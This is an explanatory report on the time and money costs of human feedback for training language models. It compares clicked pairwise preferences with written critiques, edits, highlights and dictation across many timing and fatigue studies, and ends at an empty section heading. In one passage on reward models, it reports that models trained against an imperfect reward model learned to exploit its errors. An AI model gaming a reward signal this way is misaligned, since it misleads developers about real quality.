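# The cost of human oversight when feedback moves from clicks to prose

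## What does a person do when supervising an AI by clicking, and what when writing?

Human feedback is information that people supply about an AI system's output so that developers can correct the system or train it further. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that such text need not contain any guidance on how to follow instructions, and that some of it is toxic or false. Developers therefore pay people, called annotators, to show which answers people want by judging, correcting or commenting on AI output.

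The usual method is the pairwise comparison, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same request and clicks on the better one. The main alternative considered here is the critique, in which the annotator writes what is right or wrong with an answer and often how to improve it. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert gives the standard reason for clicking: people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write the better one themselves. He says written critiques contain more information but are harder to collect, and developers seldom use them extensively. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call pairwise comparison "just a very limited way to provide feedback" and want training systems to accept corrections, demonstrations and descriptions as well.

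### One request, both procedures

In an invented example, a user tells an AI that they have 200 g of dried chickpeas and need 400 g of cooked ones for a recipe, then asks whether they have enough and how long to cook them. Answer A reads, "Soak them overnight, drain them, and simmer them in fresh water for about an hour and a half, until soft." Answer B reads, "Yes, 200 g is enough, because dried chickpeas roughly double in weight. Boil them for 20 minutes and drain."

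The first annotator reads the request and both answers, sees that following B would leave the chickpeas hard, and clicks on A. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the annotator prefers one answer. Lambert shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale, from early work on Claude, that has no midpoint and so forces a choice. The database records only that A beat B, and perhaps by how much. It doesn't record that A never answers the first question or that the first half of B is correct.

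The second annotator has to write about answer B, and produces this:

> The response is partially helpful. It answers the first question correctly, since 200 g of dried chickpeas gives a little over 400 g once cooked. The cooking time is wrong, because the chickpeas will still be hard after 20 minutes. They need to soak overnight in cold water and then simmer for an hour to an hour and a half. Replace the second sentence with that, and tell the user to taste a chickpea before draining the pot.

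*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, uses this format. Its annotators were asked to write 2 to 10 sentences, or 50 to 250 words, opening with a verdict on a scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". They could look facts up on the internet but could not use a language model. The critiques kept in the dataset averaged 438 characters, slightly more than the one above. Those on code averaged 519, apparently because code gives annotators more concrete faults to describe.

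### How clicks train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure that turns clicks into a better model, and Jiang and colleagues describe it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the language model, which means training it a little further, on good example answers. They then use the recorded comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The link between clicks and scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, the probability that a person prefers A is

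P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In the third stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favor answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

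The reward model is useful because it can stand in for the annotators, scoring millions of answers that no person has read. But when Ye and Benton (2026) trained models against an imperfect reward model in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, real quality rose and then fell within a few hundred training steps as the models came to exploit its errors. The remedy was to stop training and collect fresh judgements, so the human work recurs.

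A single click counts against all of B, including its correct first half. Over many comparisons, the reward model can learn that B had the quantity right, since other answers that get it right will win. The critique separates the correct half from the rest from the start. Much of the argument about clicks and prose is about how many comparisons it takes to recover the information in one written paragraph.

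### Three uses for a critique

A paragraph does not fit the formula above, so developers need another way to use it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts the options mainly by when the text takes effect.

The simplest use of a critique is revision, in which a developer gives the model the request, its first answer and the critique, and the model writes a new answer. In the example, the new version of B would correct the soaking and simmering. The model itself doesn't change, so it would make the same mistake for the next user.

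Another option is to train a critic, a model that writes critiques of another model's output. Wang and colleagues trained one on human critiques of 81,642 answers, and used human edits to train an editor, a model that rewrites answers in line with critiques. Using both raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests with another AI model as judge. A stronger starting model gained less, from 85.0 to 87.0. Smaller versions of the critic and editor, with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, mostly made answers worse. So a model trained on human critiques can write an unlimited number of new ones, but it must be capable enough to write good ones.

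Finally, the critique can itself serve as a training signal. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a model that takes feedback as part of its input during training, first on a fixed collection and then on its own new answers, without converting the feedback into a score. Tayal and colleagues describe a common version in which each training example consists of a request, a critique of the first answer and the corrected answer. They also report the danger that a model that learns to follow critiques may follow wrong ones just as readily. Ye and Benton more conservatively used the written feedback to train the reward model, which they then used as usual in RLHF.

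### The forms in between

Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods along a "compression spectrum", with the full critique at one end and a single preference score at the other. Annotators' work has a similar range. The table shows its main forms, using the chickpea request as the example.

| Form | What the annotator does | What developers commonly do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Clicks on A | Train a reward model |
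| Rating | Gives B 2 out of 5 | Filter or label the data |
| Highlights with tick boxes | Marks "Boil them for 20 minutes" and ticks "factually wrong" | Have a model rewrite the marked passage |
| Critique | Writes the paragraph above | Revise the answer, train a critic, or train on the text |
| Edit | Corrects B's second sentence and leaves the first alone | Pair the old version with the new one as a comparison |
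| Rubric | Lists weighted criteria: confirms the quantity, tells the user to soak, gives at least an hour of simmering | Grade many answers to the request |
| Full answer | Writes a correct reply from nothing | Train the model to imitate it |

Jiang and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which relative judgements come naturally to people but hold little information, while more informative formats are harder to collect. How informative a format is only roughly predicts the effort it takes. A rating is as quick as a click, yet Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as secondary data.

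Highlighting is the most developed compromise between clicking and writing. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) first had three annotators mark passages they liked or disliked and explain each choice in their own words. The researchers turned those explanations into tick boxes, with 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then reviewed longer answers, mostly by clicking to mark a passage and select a reason, though they could add free text. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

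An editor who finds a fault must also fix it. Wang and colleagues sent critiques to a separate group of annotators, who were asked to edit the answers accordingly. Some ignored the critiques and made the changes they thought necessary instead. These bad edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33. When the researchers checked a sample of the disagreements, the critics were right much more often than the editors. They attribute this to incentives, since an editor who admits to a serious problem creates more work for themselves, whereas a critic can mention it and move on.

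Unlike most feedback, a rubric applies to a request rather than to a single answer, so the time spent writing it can be spread over all the answers it is used to grade.

### Reading, judging and expressing

For any of these forms, an annotator spends time reading the request and the answers, judging the answers, and expressing that judgment. Judging may include looking up facts, such as how long chickpeas take to cook. Only the time spent expressing the judgment differs by definition between a click and a critique.

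How much the writing matters depends on how long the other two parts of the job take. Suppose an annotator reads 240 words a minute and types 40. The chickpea request and both answers take about 15 seconds to read, and the critique takes nearly two minutes to type, so writing takes up most of the job. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, the answers were long and the questions deliberately hard, so a plain comparison took about seven minutes. Two minutes of typing would have added less than a third to that time.

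The definition also allows the other parts to change. Someone who must give reasons may read more carefully, or check a fact that a clicker would have let pass. But a critique may also take less reading, because it can be written about a single answer, while a comparison always requires two. A fair measurement therefore has to include all the time spent on the item, not just the typing.

An experiment at Amazon suggests that annotators have already done a good part of their thinking when they click. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators make 4,200 judgements, choosing A, B or neutral. The annotators then watched replays of their sessions and talked through their reasoning. The researchers gave language models a few examples of one annotator's judgements and asked them to predict that annotator's other choices. The best set-up beat a model with no such examples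 by 9.9 percentage points, and the spoken reasoning helped more than any other addition. The annotators seem to have reached views that their clicks did not record. But they may have reconstructed some of the reasoning afterwards, and talking is quicker than writing, so the experiment cannot establish how much time and effort a written critique would take.

### Who pays whom

A laboratory usually hires annotators through a data vendor, which recruits them, runs the software they work in and delivers the finished data. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA used Scale AI for general, scientific and coding requests and a second vendor, Translated, for other languages. The two vendors brought in more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries. Scientific and coding work required a relevant degree or professional experience. Scale AI set the pay and took into account the project, the skills it needed and the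 local cost of living.

Lambert puts a typical contract for several batches of human data at about $500,000. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, then refine them during the first batches, much of which the buyer throws away. Discarding one item in five raises the price of each item kept by 25%. The laboratory also pays more for an hour of work than the annotator earns, because the vendor has to cover its own staff, software and margin. A claim that critiques are expensive could refer to either figure.

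### Cost per item and cost per improvement

The cost of one piece of feedback is straightforward to define:

cost per item = hourly price of labour × hours per item × checking multiplier.

The first two factors are standard. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes a method that estimates annotation time from document length and a fixed reading speed, then multiplies it by the annotator's pay. It adds that the assumption of equal speed often fails because annotators differ. The checking multiplier accounts for everyone else who works on the item. It is the total paid hours per accepted item divided by the hours one annotator needs to do the item once. Wang and colleagues, for instance, assigned three to five annotators to each task and kept the three critiques that agreed most closely.

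A laboratory wants a better model, so the relevant figure is total spending on feedback divided by the improvement it buys. Suppose, for illustration, that a usable comparison costs $2 and a usable critique $6. If 9,000 comparisons and 2,000 critiques produce the same gain, the comparisons cost $18,000 and the critiques only $12,000. If the same gain takes 4,000 critiques, they cost $24,000 and the comparisons are cheaper. At these prices, critiques are the cheaper way to improve the model if each one replaces more than three comparisons. Most disputes over which kind of feedback is cheaper arise because one side quotes the cost per item and the other quotes the cost per improvement.

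The number of training pairs is a poor measure of how much feedback is worth. CH-Wang and colleagues found that their full highlighting procedure took only 9% longer than a plain comparison but produced an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one, because a model rewrote each disliked passage and each rewrite formed a new pair with the original. That is more than nine times faster per pair, but the researchers warn against simply counting pairs. In head-to-head contests judged by people, the model trained on plain comparisons had an Elo rating of 1465, and the model trained on all 1,303 rewrite pairs had a rating of 1634. When the researchers used only 277 rewrite pairs, the same number as the plain comparisons, the rating was still 1620, so almost all of the advantage came from what the pairs contained. The size of that advantage is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the gap between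 1465 and 1634 runs from 4 points to 247, and the experiment used a single small model.

Ye and Benton measured improvement per answer reviewed by an expert. Their best method matched the full gain from having the expert score every answer in training, using a tenth as many reviewed answers for research plans and a third as many for short stories. Part of that reduction came from letting a reward model do most of the grading. The expert's written feedback also mattered, since reward models that received only the expert's scores failed much sooner. But the expert in these experiments was a stronger AI model, which produces a long report almost as easily as a number. With a human expert, the money saved by a tenfold reduction in reviewed answers would depend on the cost of each written report.

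## How much longer does a written critique take than a comparison?

In an experiment with very short texts, annotators took about three times as long to type a critique as to make a comparison. Ratios in other experiments range from about 1.1 to 6, depending on how much people had to read and what they had to record. The ratio probably falls towards one for long professional documents, because an expert may need an hour or more just to decide which of two is better.

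### Short summaries

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct test. For each of several thousand Reddit posts, a model wrote three summaries of about 22 words. An annotator clicked on the better of two, wrote feedback on the third, and wrote an ideal summary from scratch. The same person did all three tasks for a given post. The feedback had to address the most important shortcoming, but annotators could word it however they liked. The data company Surge AI supplied the annotators, 31 of whom passed a screening.

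On average, the comparison took 61.5 seconds, the feedback 182.5 seconds and the ideal summary 195.5 seconds.

Typing accounts for little of the two-minute gap between the comparison and the feedback. The feedback averaged 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 15 words, which take 23 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. Annotators presumably spent most of the extra time working out what to write. In 77% of cases the feedback concerned coverage, meaning the summary had left out something important, and an annotator can check that only by going back to the post. An annotator who only has to choose can stop as soon as one summary looks worse.

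The ideal summaries were twice as long as the feedback but took only 13 seconds longer to write, a difference not much larger than the uncertainty in the averages. Scheurer and colleagues expected feedback to be quicker because criticising a piece of work is usually easier than doing it, but the advantage is tiny with texts this short.

The researchers timed work on 200 posts and discarded times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes. That probably removed the fastest comparisons and the slowest written feedback, so the true ratio may be higher than three. The order of the tasks could also matter, since the time for whichever came first would include reading the post. The summaries came from a model older than ChatGPT. A better model's faults are harder to find, so writing feedback would take longer, though so would a careful comparison.

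Written feedback can be quicker than this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built MINT, a test of how well models solve problems over several turns using tools and feedback. They gave two annotators 113 partly finished attempts at reasoning, coding and simulated household tasks, and asked them to write the next piece of feedback as if they were chatting with ChatGPT. Each piece took 96 seconds on average, about half as long as in the Reddit experiment. One turn of this feedback helped GPT-3.5 nearly as much as one from the stronger GPT-4. It went on to solve 32.7% of the tasks with human feedback and 33.6% with GPT-4's. But the researchers didn't time any comparisons of the same material, so the study doesn't show how much longer writing takes than comparing.

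### Long answers

CH-Wang and colleagues measured a far smaller gap with their highlighting procedure. The procedure took 455 seconds and a plain comparison took 419, a ratio of 1.09. These figures exclude extreme times, which the researchers removed to reduce the influence of breaks. Annotators highlighted both answers, then chose the better one and briefly explained why, but they did not write a full prose critique.

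The researchers think the gap was small because even a plain comparison made annotators read closely and form reasons for their preference.

The small gap is more surprising given that an annotator made about ten highlights and 40 ticks for each pair, based on 5.2 marks per answer and 3.8 reasons per mark. Nobody can do that in 36 seconds. Annotators may have marked passages during time they would otherwise have spent rereading and deliberating. Highlighting may also save effort, because the annotator doesn't have to remember where the problems were. Alternatively, the 419-second baseline may be too high, for instance because the people who produced it had less practice. The researchers don't say whether the same annotators produced both averages, or whether they worked on the same answers. The ratio of 1.09 therefore deserves less weight than the ratio of three from the Reddit experiment.

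### Explaining a judgement aloud

The largest ratio comes from He and colleagues, whose annotators compared pairs of replies in short conversations and later explained their judgements aloud. For helpfulness, the click took 57.4 seconds on average and the explanation 275.3 seconds, for a total of 332.7. For harmlessness, the click took 56.2 seconds and the explanation 308.5, for a total of 364.7. The totals are 5.8 and 6.5 times as long as the clicks alone.

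A critique would probably take less time than these explanations. The interface asked annotators to explain how they understood the conversation, how they assessed the replies and why they made their choice, whereas a critique needs only the assessment. The researchers also removed idle pauses of more than 30 seconds from the time spent clicking but counted the full length of each recording. Some long recordings raised the averages too. For helpfulness, the median explanation lasted 210 seconds, more than a minute less than the mean.

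### Ranking and editing

Annotators can also correct an answer instead of describing its faults. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, timed two ways of doing this and compared them with ranking. Three annotators worked on 21 requests to describe an image, using one of three methods for each request:

- ranking four answers from best to worst;
- editing one answer by hand until it was good enough to use as a training example;
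- correcting one answer in onPanda, a tool that the researchers built themselves.

In onPanda, the annotator finds the first wrong word or word fragment and replaces it by clicking one of the model's alternatives or by typing. The model then rewrites everything after that point, and the annotator reads on to the next mistake. The annotators rotated through the methods, and none worked on the same request twice.

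The median time for editing by hand was twice that for ranking (681 seconds against 336), but the mean was only 4% higher (711 against 684), because ranking four long answers took very long on a few hard requests. The mean is the better guide to cost, since a laboratory pays for all the hours that people work. Correction in onPanda had a median of 330 seconds and a mean of 516, so on average it took a quarter less time than ranking.

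Three annotators and 21 requests are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since each method used different software. The experiment also included no written critiques. Still, it shows that a richer form of feedback can take less time than a ranking when the annotator reads one answer instead of four.

The table shows the mean times from all five studies.

| Study | Material | Comparison or ranking | Richer feedback | Ratio |
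|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues | Very short summaries | 61.5 s | 182.5 s for written feedback on another summary | 3.0 |
| Wang and colleagues (MINT) | Partly solved problems | Not timed | 96 s for one turn of written feedback | None |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Long answers | 419 s | 455 s for highlights, tick boxes, optional text and a comparison | 1.1 |
| He and colleagues | Replies in a conversation | 56–57 s | 333–365 s for a judgement and a spoken explanation | 5.8–6.5 |
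| Yang and colleagues (onPanda) | Image descriptions | 684 s to rank four answers | 711 s to edit one answer by hand | 1.0 |

### Are these ratios comparable?

Averaging the ratios would be a mistake because the people in these studies did very different jobs, and the ratio's meaning changes from row to row. In the Reddit experiment, it compares written feedback with a click, as alternatives. For the highlights and the spoken explanations, it compares a click plus something extra with a click alone. Collecting both the click and the written feedback on Reddit summaries would take 244 seconds, four times as long as the click alone.

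Adding the extra seconds from each study to the same starting point gives an estimate of how much the length of the comparison matters. Highlights added 36 seconds, written feedback would add 182.5, and spoken explanations added 275 to 309.

| Extra feedback | Ratio if the comparison takes 60 s | Ratio if the comparison takes 419 s |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights and tick boxes | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Written feedback | 4.0 | 1.4 |
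| Spoken explanation | 5.6–6.1 | 1.7 |

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the extra time would stay the same on different material. They suggest that both factors matter. What the annotator has to record makes a large difference when the comparison is quick, but five minutes of talking adds less than three-quarters to the time of a seven-minute comparison.

In the Reddit experiment, the same people did both jobs on the same posts, so the differences between the studies do not undermine its result, but they limit how widely it applies. None of these researchers timed a full typed critique of a long AI answer against a comparison of similar answers, so the ratio for that case has to be calculated.

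### How answer length changes the ratio

Suppose, as in the chickpea example, that an annotator reads 240 words a minute and types 40. Judging takes 30 seconds, and writing a 120-word critique takes 180. To keep the example simple, ignore the time needed to read the request. If the annotator makes a comparison and then adds a critique, the ratio to a comparison alone is

ratio = 1 + writing time / (reading time + judging time).

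Comparing two 50-word answers takes 55 seconds, including 25 seconds of reading. Adding a written critique raises the total to 235 seconds, 4.3 times as long. Comparing two 1,000-word answers takes 530 seconds, including 500 seconds of reading. Adding the same critique raises that total to 710 seconds, only 1.3 times as long.

A critique can also replace the comparison, and the annotator then needs to read only one answer. The last two columns of the table cover this case.

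| Words per answer | Comparison | Comparison plus critique | Ratio | Critique of one answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 s | 235 s | 4.3 | 223 s | 4.0 |
| 200 | 130 s | 310 s | 2.4 | 260 s | 2.0 |
| 500 | 280 s | 460 s | 1.6 | 335 s | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 530 s | 710 s | 1.3 | 460 s | 0.9 |

Under these assumptions, critiquing one answer is quicker than comparing two when each answer is longer than 720 words. At 720 words, not having to read a second answer saves the annotator three minutes, which is as long as it takes to write the critique.

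The most questionable assumption is that a critique takes 180 seconds to write regardless of the answer's length. Annotators usually have more to criticise in a longer answer. A 250-word critique, the maximum under the HelpSteer3 instructions, would take 375 seconds to type and raise the ratio for two 1,000-word answers from 1.3 to 1.7. If critiques grew in proportion to the answers, the ratio would not fall as answers got longer.

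Longer judging would instead make the critique a smaller proportional addition. Thirty seconds is very little time to judge two 1,000-word answers, particularly if the annotator has to check facts. If judging took five minutes, the comparison would take 800 seconds and the critique would add less than a quarter to that.

### Comparing professional work

Comparisons can be very slow when the output is a report, a spreadsheet or a body of code. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation received a request, any accompanying files, and two or more finished pieces of work that were not labeled by source. They ranked the pieces and wrote detailed justifications.

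Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Experts took 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, according to software logs. Professionals estimated that doing the same tasks from scratch took them an average of 404 minutes, so grading a task for the first time took about a quarter as long as doing it.

The 109 minutes include the time graders spent writing justifications. Patwardhan and colleagues do not report the writing time separately, but it would have to be very long to make the total much longer than the comparison alone. If the justification took 20 minutes, for example, the comparison alone would have taken 89 minutes, and the ratio of total time to comparison time would be 1.2.

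Engineers needed a similar amount of time in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026). Three of them, each with at least three years' experience in AI, compared 40 pairs of plans, each with its code, for testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. For each pair, they studied the agent's source code and records of its runs as well as the two plans and their code, then judged the pair on five dimensions. This took 68 minutes on average, or nearly 14 minutes per judgement. A three-minute comment on every judgement would have added 15 minutes to each pair, or 22%.

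In *Exposía* (2026), university instructors reviewed students' research proposals by writing comments in the text and scoring each proposal against a list of criteria. A review typically took two to four hours early in the semester, and practice cut that to one to two hours within the semester. Scoring a proposal without writing a review also took about one to two hours. These are rough estimates of work on human writing, and nobody compared two proposals, but they fit the idea that comments add little time for a practised reader who has to work through the whole document anyway.

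*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed 51 practising lawyers as they evaluated AI-written legal work, such as emails to clients and checklists for transactions. For each task, a lawyer received three versions and either compared them in pairs or scored each one against a rubric. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes. Scoring one version took 4.73 minutes, about 2.5 times as long, even though the lawyers didn't have to write a critique.

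The comparisons were fast partly because all three used the same three documents. After the first comparison, a lawyer had only one new document to read, and after the second, none. The researchers also suspect that some lawyers took shortcuts, such as favoring the longer version. They had produced versions of different quality, and the better ones tended to be longer. When they reversed the lengths in a follow-up, they estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance in choosing the better version. They caution that this need not be a bias, since good legal work may have to be longer to cover more possibilities. The comparisons also identified the better version in 67% of cases, compared with 54% for the rubric scores.

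The gap between two minutes and 109 minutes has several causes, including the number of files and the written justifications in GDPval. It also suggests that the time for a comparison depends heavily on how carefully the annotator reads. A click does not show whether the annotator read every page or glanced at the headings. Skimming is easier to detect when the annotator has to write down specific faults.

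This could make critiques look slower than they are. In the example with two 1,000-word answers, an annotator who read only half of each would finish the comparison in 280 seconds. Someone who read everything and wrote a critique would take 710 seconds, or 2.5 times as long. More than half of the difference would come from reading that the first annotator skipped.

### Speaking instead of typing

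Dictation reduces only the time spent expressing a judgement. If an annotator speaks 150 words a minute, the 78-word chickpea critique takes 31 seconds to say instead of nearly two minutes to type. Checking the transcript at normal reading speed takes another 20 seconds, so dictation saves a little over a minute.

In the worked example, dictating and checking a 120-word critique would take 78 seconds instead of 180. For two 50-word answers, a comparison with a critique would then take 2.4 times as long as a comparison alone, down from 4.3 times. For two 1,000-word answers, the ratio would fall only from 1.3 to 1.1, because reading takes most of the time.

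These figures assume the annotator knows what to say. In the Reddit experiment, typing accounted for about 23 of the 182.5 seconds. Even if dictation had reduced that to six seconds, the job would have been only 9% shorter. An expert who spends an hour comparing two reports and then gives a 500-word critique would also save about 10% of the total time, since typing the critique would take 12.5 minutes and dictating and checking it about five and a half.

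People may also say more than they would write. If the annotators talked without a break at 150 words a minute, even the shorter set of spoken explanations that He and colleagues recorded would run to roughly 700 words each, nearly three times the maximum length of a HelpSteer3 critique. A language model could condense a recording into a paragraph, but the annotator would then have to check that the paragraph was faithful. None of these researchers timed dictated critiques against typed ones, so it is not yet clear how much of the calculated time saving would remain in practice.

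## Does writing critiques tire people more than choosing between answers?

If writing critiques tires people faster than comparing answers, a laboratory pays for more weak work than the average time per item suggests, because the average doesn't show how work changes between an annotator's first hour and their last. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by following people through sessions of both tasks on the same AI answers, and the nearest evidence is mixed. People skip written questions far more often than multiple-choice ones, but the clearest declines within a session were found in clicking tasks. In two small studies, people who gave feedback in words reported no more strain than people who made comparisons.

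### Signs of fatigue

Researchers can't observe fatigue directly, so they look for slower work, more errors, shorter text, skipped items and people who quit. Speed is the least reliable sign, because both practice and careless reading make people faster. People also differ from one another. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each judged 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds a pair. A drop in quality late in a session is therefore weak evidence of fatigue unless the same people did the early and late work.

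Choosing between answers and writing critiques could also tire people in different ways. Someone who makes 60 quick comparisons an hour repeats one small act, so fatigue would likely lead them to click without thinking. Writing 20 critiques an hour requires finding something to say each time, and a tired writer would likely turn in short or generic paragraphs.

### Sessions of clicking

The best record of a clicking session comes from *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026), a test of stereotypes in language models. Thirty-four volunteers used a web app to check cards that each showed three AI-written Ukrainian sentences, swiping right to accept a card and left to reject it. They rejected 31.3% of the first five cards and took a median of 44 seconds per card. The rejection rate was still 28.7% on cards 11 to 20, then fell to 9.6% on cards 21 to 50. After card 50 it was 6.9%,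 and the median time was 17.4 seconds.

Part of the fall in rejections reflects who stays for long sessions, since the six most active annotators rejected less in general. But each of those six also rejected fewer sets after their 20th card than before it. Rejecting a set took more work than accepting it because the app asked for a reason, so tired annotators had a motive to accept. Card order may explain some of the rest, because the app first showed disputed sets and sets that earlier reviewers had flagged, so the later sets may have been better.

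*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral, with two more labels for unclear cases. Their agreement, corrected for chance and with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also gave the same label several times in a row more often as the work went on, which suggests they were labeling automatically.

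Tiredness may not be the main cause of lower agreement, though. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels came more than a day apart. The students labeled the later batches during tests and end-of-semester work, and spread them over weeks. Agreement also held steady between the first and second batches, even though the students sped up the most then.

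It is hard to run the same analysis on the comparisons that train chatbots. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the available datasets usually lack records of time on task, breaks and workload. They explain that more clicks would average out random mistakes by strained annotators, but if strain pushed many annotators in the same direction, such as towards longer answers, the reward model would learn that preference as though it were a judgement of quality. They have not yet tested this hypothesis.

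### Months of clicking and writing

One study covers both writing and clicking, although the writing was much simpler than a critique. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed nine million image annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some workers wrote short descriptions, some wrote questions with answers, and some clicked to verify what others had written. The table shows how workers who completed at least 100 tasks changed between the start and end of their time on the job.

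| Work | Accuracy | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing descriptions | 97.9% to 96.6% | Distinct word pairs fell from 82.4% to 78.4% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% to 87.5% | Distinct word pairs fell from 60.7% to 54.0% |
| Verifying by clicking | 88.1% to 89.0% | Time per item fell from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds |

Neither task tired people much. People who wrote critiques became a little more repetitive, and about 7% of those describing images came to rely on stock phrases that would fit almost any picture. People who chose between answers became about 25% faster without losing accuracy.

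These workers could stop whenever they liked, so the tired ones could rest or leave before their work got worse. A study that measures people over weeks or months can also miss a decline within an afternoon. A description of about five words takes far less effort to write than a critique.

In a second experiment by Hata and colleagues, which involved only clicking, fewer than 10% of workers were still participating by the 50th task. When workers could see their accuracy and had to keep it above 96%, 200 of 267 stopped after falling below that threshold. Fear of having work rejected may therefore make people quit as much as tiredness does. *ReactionBench* (2026) asked annotators to explain people's reactions to videos in writing, and excluded from the finished set the work of two who stopped after four items. It had no clicking group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the writing made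 them quit.

### Can writing be the lighter job?

The closest test of workload comes from robotics. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis to watch videos of a robot helping in a kitchen and say how it should behave. Each person used three methods in varying order: a questionnaire, pairwise comparisons, and open feedback, typed or spoken. They then rated the workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard survey that includes mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration.

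Participants rated open feedback as less of a burden than comparisons on every scale. It took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average and ran to 73 words. Full coverage by comparison would have needed 153 choices, but participants made only about 41 within the 30-minute limit. They were therefore rating six minutes of talking or typing against half an hour of choosing. At that pace, a participant could have made only eight or nine comparisons in the time the open feedback took. The study shows that people prefer a few sentences to dozens of choices, but not that one critique is less tiring than one comparison. The physical effort of responding also matters more for people with paralysis than for most annotators.

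Another robot study, *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), compared typed feedback with choices item by item. Typing took less time, partly because users watched one robot movement instead of two. Users found typing more time-efficient but choosing more convenient.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, gave 36 crowd workers 30 questions each about which of two imaginary mushrooms was better. One group of 12 only chose. A second group also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and a third did both and described in words which features mattered. The third group did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than the group that only chose. The second group, which made extra choices but wrote nothing, was more frustrated and slower.

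That pattern is odd because the third group did everything the second did and also wrote. The most likely explanation is that groups of 12 are too small to average out differences between people. The result is weak evidence that writing adds no burden, but it counts against the idea that clicking is always easier than writing.

Having to name faults may also keep annotators reading carefully, whereas a volunteer in the WarBias app could accept a card without reading it. But CH-Wang and colleagues note that comparing answers may be what made annotators read closely in their highlighting study, and they suggest testing whether annotators would work as well with one answer at a time. Annotators who write critiques can also take shortcuts, such as using stock phrases or having a chatbot write the critique.

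### Skipped questions and shrinking answers

Surveys can stand in for the missing experiment because many mix multiple-choice questions with free-text boxes. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* examined 92 open questions from its online panel of US adults. People skipped about 18% of open questions on average, against 1% to 2% of closed ones. Mental effort mattered most, with a median skip rate three times as high for the most demanding open questions as for the easiest. For example, 3% of Democrats declined to name their preferred presidential candidate, while 52% of respondents skipped a question asking for further ways to reduce racial inequality.

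In Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023), people also skipped questions more often when longer answers were requested. The median skip rate was 17% for questions that called for several sentences and 12% for those that called for a word or a short sentence. Phone users skipped more often than computer users, and their answers averaged 80 characters, compared with 113 for computer users.

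Skipping a question near the start of a survey shows reluctance more than fatigue, so a better test of fatigue is whether answers get worse later on. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) tested this in a web survey in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*. According to Revilla and Hoehne (2020), they found that people skipped more questions near the end, wrote shorter open answers and varied their answers less in grids of closed questions. Both open and closed answers got worse, as one would expect if people were tired. Schmidt, Gummer and Roßmann (2020), in *Effects of Respondent and Survey Characteristics on the Response Quality*, also found that an open question got fewer interpretable answers the later it came.

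These findings apply only partly to paid annotation. A survey respondent can usually leave a box empty without penalty, while an annotator who does so may lose the pay for that item. Reluctant annotators would therefore be more likely to write thin critiques than to skip them.

### Teachers who compare and teachers who mark

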